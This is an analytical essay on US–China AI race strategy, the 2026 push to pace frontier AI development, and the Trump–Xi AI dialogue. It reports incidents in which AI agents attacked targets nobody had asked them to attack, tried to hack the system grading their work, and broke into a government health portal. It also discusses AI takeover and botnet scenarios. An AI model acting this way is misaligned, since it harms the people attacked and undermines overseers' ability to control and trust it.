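*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whichever country gets it first, by making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. This would reduce the benefit of attacking first and leave the president with more options afterwards. The plan is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

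The idea comes from the Cold War. A country with missiles on hidden submarines could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, so it had less reason to fire first in a crisis. Mazarr describes a similar approach in which each country would promise not to attack the other's AI projects, while improving its intelligence gathering and continuing to invest in AI. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cybersecurity and prepare society to recover from disasters.

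Rideout and MAIM lead to opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because successful cyberattacks make missile strikes less likely. Mazarr would protect data centres as well as possible.

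Whether protecting an American AGI project makes a Chinese attack less likely depends on whether being first would be decisive. If AGI brings only gradual advantages, China can live with a well-protected American project, and protection removes the temptation to attack it. If AGI could let the United States overthrow the Chinese government, Beijing would conclude from the same protection that it must attack before the work is finished. Frelinger and Mueller's plan is therefore most convincing to someone who already agrees with Mazarr that progress will be gradual. The plan also does little to keep the United States from losing control of its own AI, although Mazarr's version includes work on that problem.

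Spreading a company's chips among many sites makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all, but also harder for the company to train a very large model. A government in a hurry to win would be tempted to put the chips together and accept the risk of an attack.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who described the trust dilemma, argue that a country would have to overcome three dangers to win a race to superintelligence. It could provoke a war with its rival, lose control of its AI, or allow whoever controlled the AI to seize power at home. All three dangers grow as the AI becomes more powerful. An AI that could defeat China's nuclear forces would give China a reason to attack before the AI was ready. Its makers would also struggle to stop it, and it could let an American president ignore Congress and the courts.

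Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case by accepting the assumptions behind racing and showing what else follows from them. They list five possible catastrophes, each capable of killing 100 million people or doing comparable harm. AI could take over, people could misuse an obedient AI, a country could start a preventive war, rapid disruption could cause society to collapse, or people could gradually give up power to AI systems that had always followed instructions. Because these scenarios rest on different assumptions, rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

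Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race first and then make AI safe. They object that China might attack before the United States had superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could empower a dictator at home. They also question whether Washington would stop to make AI safe once it was ahead, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

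Supporters of racing can object that the argument about war assumes China shares the American belief that superintelligence would be decisive, which many Chinese officials apparently do not. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that such doubt makes preventive war less likely. The United States might then win the race before China became alarmed enough to act. But a US government that publicly promises global dominance makes such alarm more likely, and Beijing may also change its mind as it sees what American models can do.

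American nuclear weapons deter China from bombing American data centres today, even if a future superintelligence could overcome them. China's leaders would have to choose between almost certain retaliation now and a possible defeat later, and they might well wait. Rendall and colleagues agree that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war over an apparently harmless computer project, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The belief that superintelligence would let one country defeat the other makes racing attractive and therefore increases the danger of war, though it does not make war inevitable.

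The argument about losing control also has a gap, because a powerful AI is not necessarily disobedient. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing usually reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. This is a good reason to build advanced models, but it gives little reason to build the next ones before researchers understand them. That might take a year, and a country that feared losing its lead would be reluctant to wait that long.

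In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which neither country knows what the other can do, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues there that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's case also depends on openness, which would be hard to maintain because a country that thought AGI would decide the future would have strong reason to hide its progress.

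The strongest remaining argument for racing is that losing could be worse than any of these risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race regardless. They think that is implausible for China, and that American policy can affect what China does. Someone more pessimistic about Beijing could accept every danger they describe and still choose to race, as long as racing did not increase those dangers by more than it reduced the chance of a Chinese victory.

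The US government could also try to stay ahead by slowing China down instead of speeding up American development. Chip controls would give American companies more time to work on safety, so the argument about losing control applies much less to them. The argument about war still applies, because a China that expected to be shut out permanently would have the motive for war that Pavel and colleagues describe in Mushroom Cloud Computing.

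People who want to win customers and set technical standards, as David Sacks did, can reject the whole argument because they do not expect AGI to let anyone dominate the world. But they then have much less reason to fear coming second. If China could sell the first AGI and an American company could sell a better one a year later, accepting even a small risk of catastrophe to avoid that one-year delay would make little sense.

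## The 2026 dispute over slowing down and the Trump–Xi talks

In 2026 a public political dispute centred on the claim that the United States cannot slow AI development because China would win the race. Executives and researchers at the leading American AI companies asked for ways to slow development, and officials in Washington responded by citing competition with China. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI at each meeting.

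### The July letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

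The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet ask anyone to use it. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once. Someone who doubts that automated research is near could still support the request, because a method for checking a rival's training runs might take years to develop.

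The letter had more than 1,200 signatures one day after publication, according to Fortune (2026), and later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

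John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge makes restraint easier in a stag hunt. But the 20 most prominent signatories all worked for American organisations, so the statement is little evidence that Chinese companies would hold back too.

### Amodei's call to slow down

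The dispute reached a much larger audience on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post on X had 172 million views nine days later, when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

That weekend Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The July letter had asked for the ability to slow down, but Amodei wrote that companies should do so. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to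 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei agrees with supporters of racing that safety researchers need advanced models. He says a pause therefore made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

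His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside specialists work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, and report on whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** the United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

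Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. They could verify a later slowdown, but admitting them does not slow development. The second part needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Anthropic therefore asked for a slower pace without promising to adopt one alone, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government authority over the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky. Amodei still rejects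 a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis had also backed it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the legislation met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Terry made this judgement after one day, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reported that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. The White House has also accepted part of the idea. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

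### Sacks, Johnson and the China objection

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a leading company was trying to write rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge is plausible, since Anthropic can pay for audits more easily than a start-up can. But most of Amodei's proposals target the companies with the most advanced models, so they would restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals first.

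Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Anthropic as Sacks is but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI commercially and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so he does not want the industry to police itself.

Most politicians who opposed a slowdown cited China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 22 September that the country would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they build, but also said the United States had to stay ahead. Trump went further and called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

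Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination. He also sees a contradiction in arguing that AI might become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances while assuming that Americans would still control it.

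American voters seem more willing to accept a slower pace than Johnson's argument implies. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found the same year that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Both polls came before the incidents and resignations of 2026, which may have raised support for a slower pace further. But voters who fear China might answer Gallup differently if the choice were between rules and a Chinese lead.

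### What a slower pace would cost

One reply to Johnson is that the United States can afford some caution because it is already ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the blog of the *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. It estimates that the rules safety advocates have concretely proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that meant 2% less useful computing power, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.8. At the growth rate in *AI 2027*, where effective compute rises fourfold a year, the cost to the American lead would be:

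12 × log(10 ÷ 9.8) ÷ log(4) ≈ 0.17 months

That is about five days, which is unlikely to decide a race. But the estimate covers measures such as safety tests, and Amodei's speed limit would cause a much longer delay. If Chinese laboratories kept improving at full speed, one 90-day wait would use up almost all of the 93-day lead on the Progress Index, or a little over a third of the eight-month lead estimated by CAISI. Companies might have to wait again for each much stronger model.

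The wait would probably use up less of the American lead than that. It would restrict only the use of a new model to build its successor, so other research could continue. The American lead is also probably longer than public tests show, because of unreleased models. And Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. But nobody knows how much of China's pace depends on copying. If it is only a little, the United States could lose most of its lead after a few waits.

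Amodei therefore wants to combine a slowdown with tighter export controls, so that China falls further behind while American companies take more time. He claims that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that Beijing is more likely to cooperate on safety if the US is comfortably ahead in AI capabilities, as Anthropic also argued in May. Ding's objection that chip controls discourage Chinese cooperation applies here too.

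Chip sales were already smaller than some supporters of the controls had feared. After the Shenzhen meeting Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thought those chips were many years behind. If orders stay low, China will not get the millions of H200s that, in the *AI 2027* calculation, could have erased the American advantage, and the United States will have more time to spend on safety.

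Others want a deal with China, so that the United States would not have to give up any of its lead. Pause AI, a campaign group that Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme on the subject, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. The Institute for Progress more modestly recommends that Washington use its official AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying what each country is doing. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

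### How Beijing heard the argument

Chinese state media treated Amodei's and Johnson's positions as two versions of the same policy. A Global Times article, reprinted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), quoted experts who thought both camps wanted to preserve American dominance. They believed officials hoped to keep the lead by going faster, while companies hoped to keep it by pressing China to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

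The article makes a good point about Amodei, who called for stronger chip controls and action against distillation in the same essay in which he called for restraint. A Chinese official reading it would see a request that China accept limits while falling further behind. The article is weaker on the differences between the camps. Outside evaluators and a government that could block training would restrict American companies regardless of what China did, and Johnson opposed a moratorium on the same companies that Amodei wanted to slow.

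Trump described fear of AI as a plot to help China win, while the Chinese commentators described it as a plot to help the United States. Each side assumed that a slowdown would mostly restrain its own country, which is a poor start for a negotiation but also suggests that neither was sure who would gain.

Beijing's official language was milder. On 21 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development of AI. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries should share governance rules and technical standards. In Washington in September, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay in November expressed the fear behind that phrase more bluntly. But a government can keep AI under human control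 without slowing its development, and Xi's statements do not commit China to limiting its laboratories.

### May: an agreement to talk

The two governments had tried an AI dialogue before, when their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. The Geneva dialogue ended after Trump returned to office.

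The delegations had also wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, that treated the talks as a way to manage dangerous technology. China's Foreign Ministry seems to have seen them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks.

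Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026 and said afterwards that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including in biology, nuclear weapons and hacking. Salvador's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (2026) presented this as a major step towards agreements. On the Chinese side, Guo said on 19 May that the two leaders had constructive exchanges and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but he did not mention guardrails.

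Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside any government's control, and thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. By late July no date had been set, and China was asking for technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026). Officials made contact at G20 meetings shortly before the September talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies, Domino Theory reported.

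### September: the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, which lasted from 23 to 25 September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The resulting text is part of a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which came out late on the last evening. China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages of both, and they do not quite match:

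| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the new term. In a crisis, a Chinese official who took "super intelligence" in its usual sense, rather than as Trump's name for all AI, could argue that the escape of a present-day model was not an "SI incident". The dates in the two texts also differ, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

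The two passages promise an exchange of views and a means of communication. They do not limit what either country may build, provide for inspections, or penalize a government that stays silent. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not say what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody knew what each side would have to tell the other. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, it is unclear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing, or how soon.

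Even so, the channel is close to the one that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted, and it requires much less of each side than a slowdown would. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

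Kratsios soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines and preparations for verification. Kratsios might accept those if the two governments ran them alone, but he would clearly reject an international body with power over American laboratories.

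### November: Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The new American restrictions on rented chips took effect the same day. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

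In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination and Trump rejected global rules, which complicates the claim that China is the obstacle to shared rules. But Xi offered no limit on Chinese development that Trump could have accepted or refused, so this was not a real test of Chinese restraint.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

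Either version would go beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi affirmed that statement together, whereas the source for the new agreement is Bessent's description. The Chinese ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without a shared text, neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because an officer who approves every suggestion a machine makes is still technically involved in the decision.

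By early December, there was no public sign that the AI exchange promised for November had taken place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but at a summit, not a session of the new dialogue. Officials may have met privately, but the two governments would probably have publicised a meeting about AI, since they had publicised one about tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had announced the first meeting of the countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November.

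The trade agreements were also much more precise than anything the two countries said about AI. They cover tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Neither country can count dangerous training runs the way it can count coal shipments.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue depends heavily on their relationship. The earlier Geneva talks ended when one of the two presidents changed, and in Shenzhen Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem.
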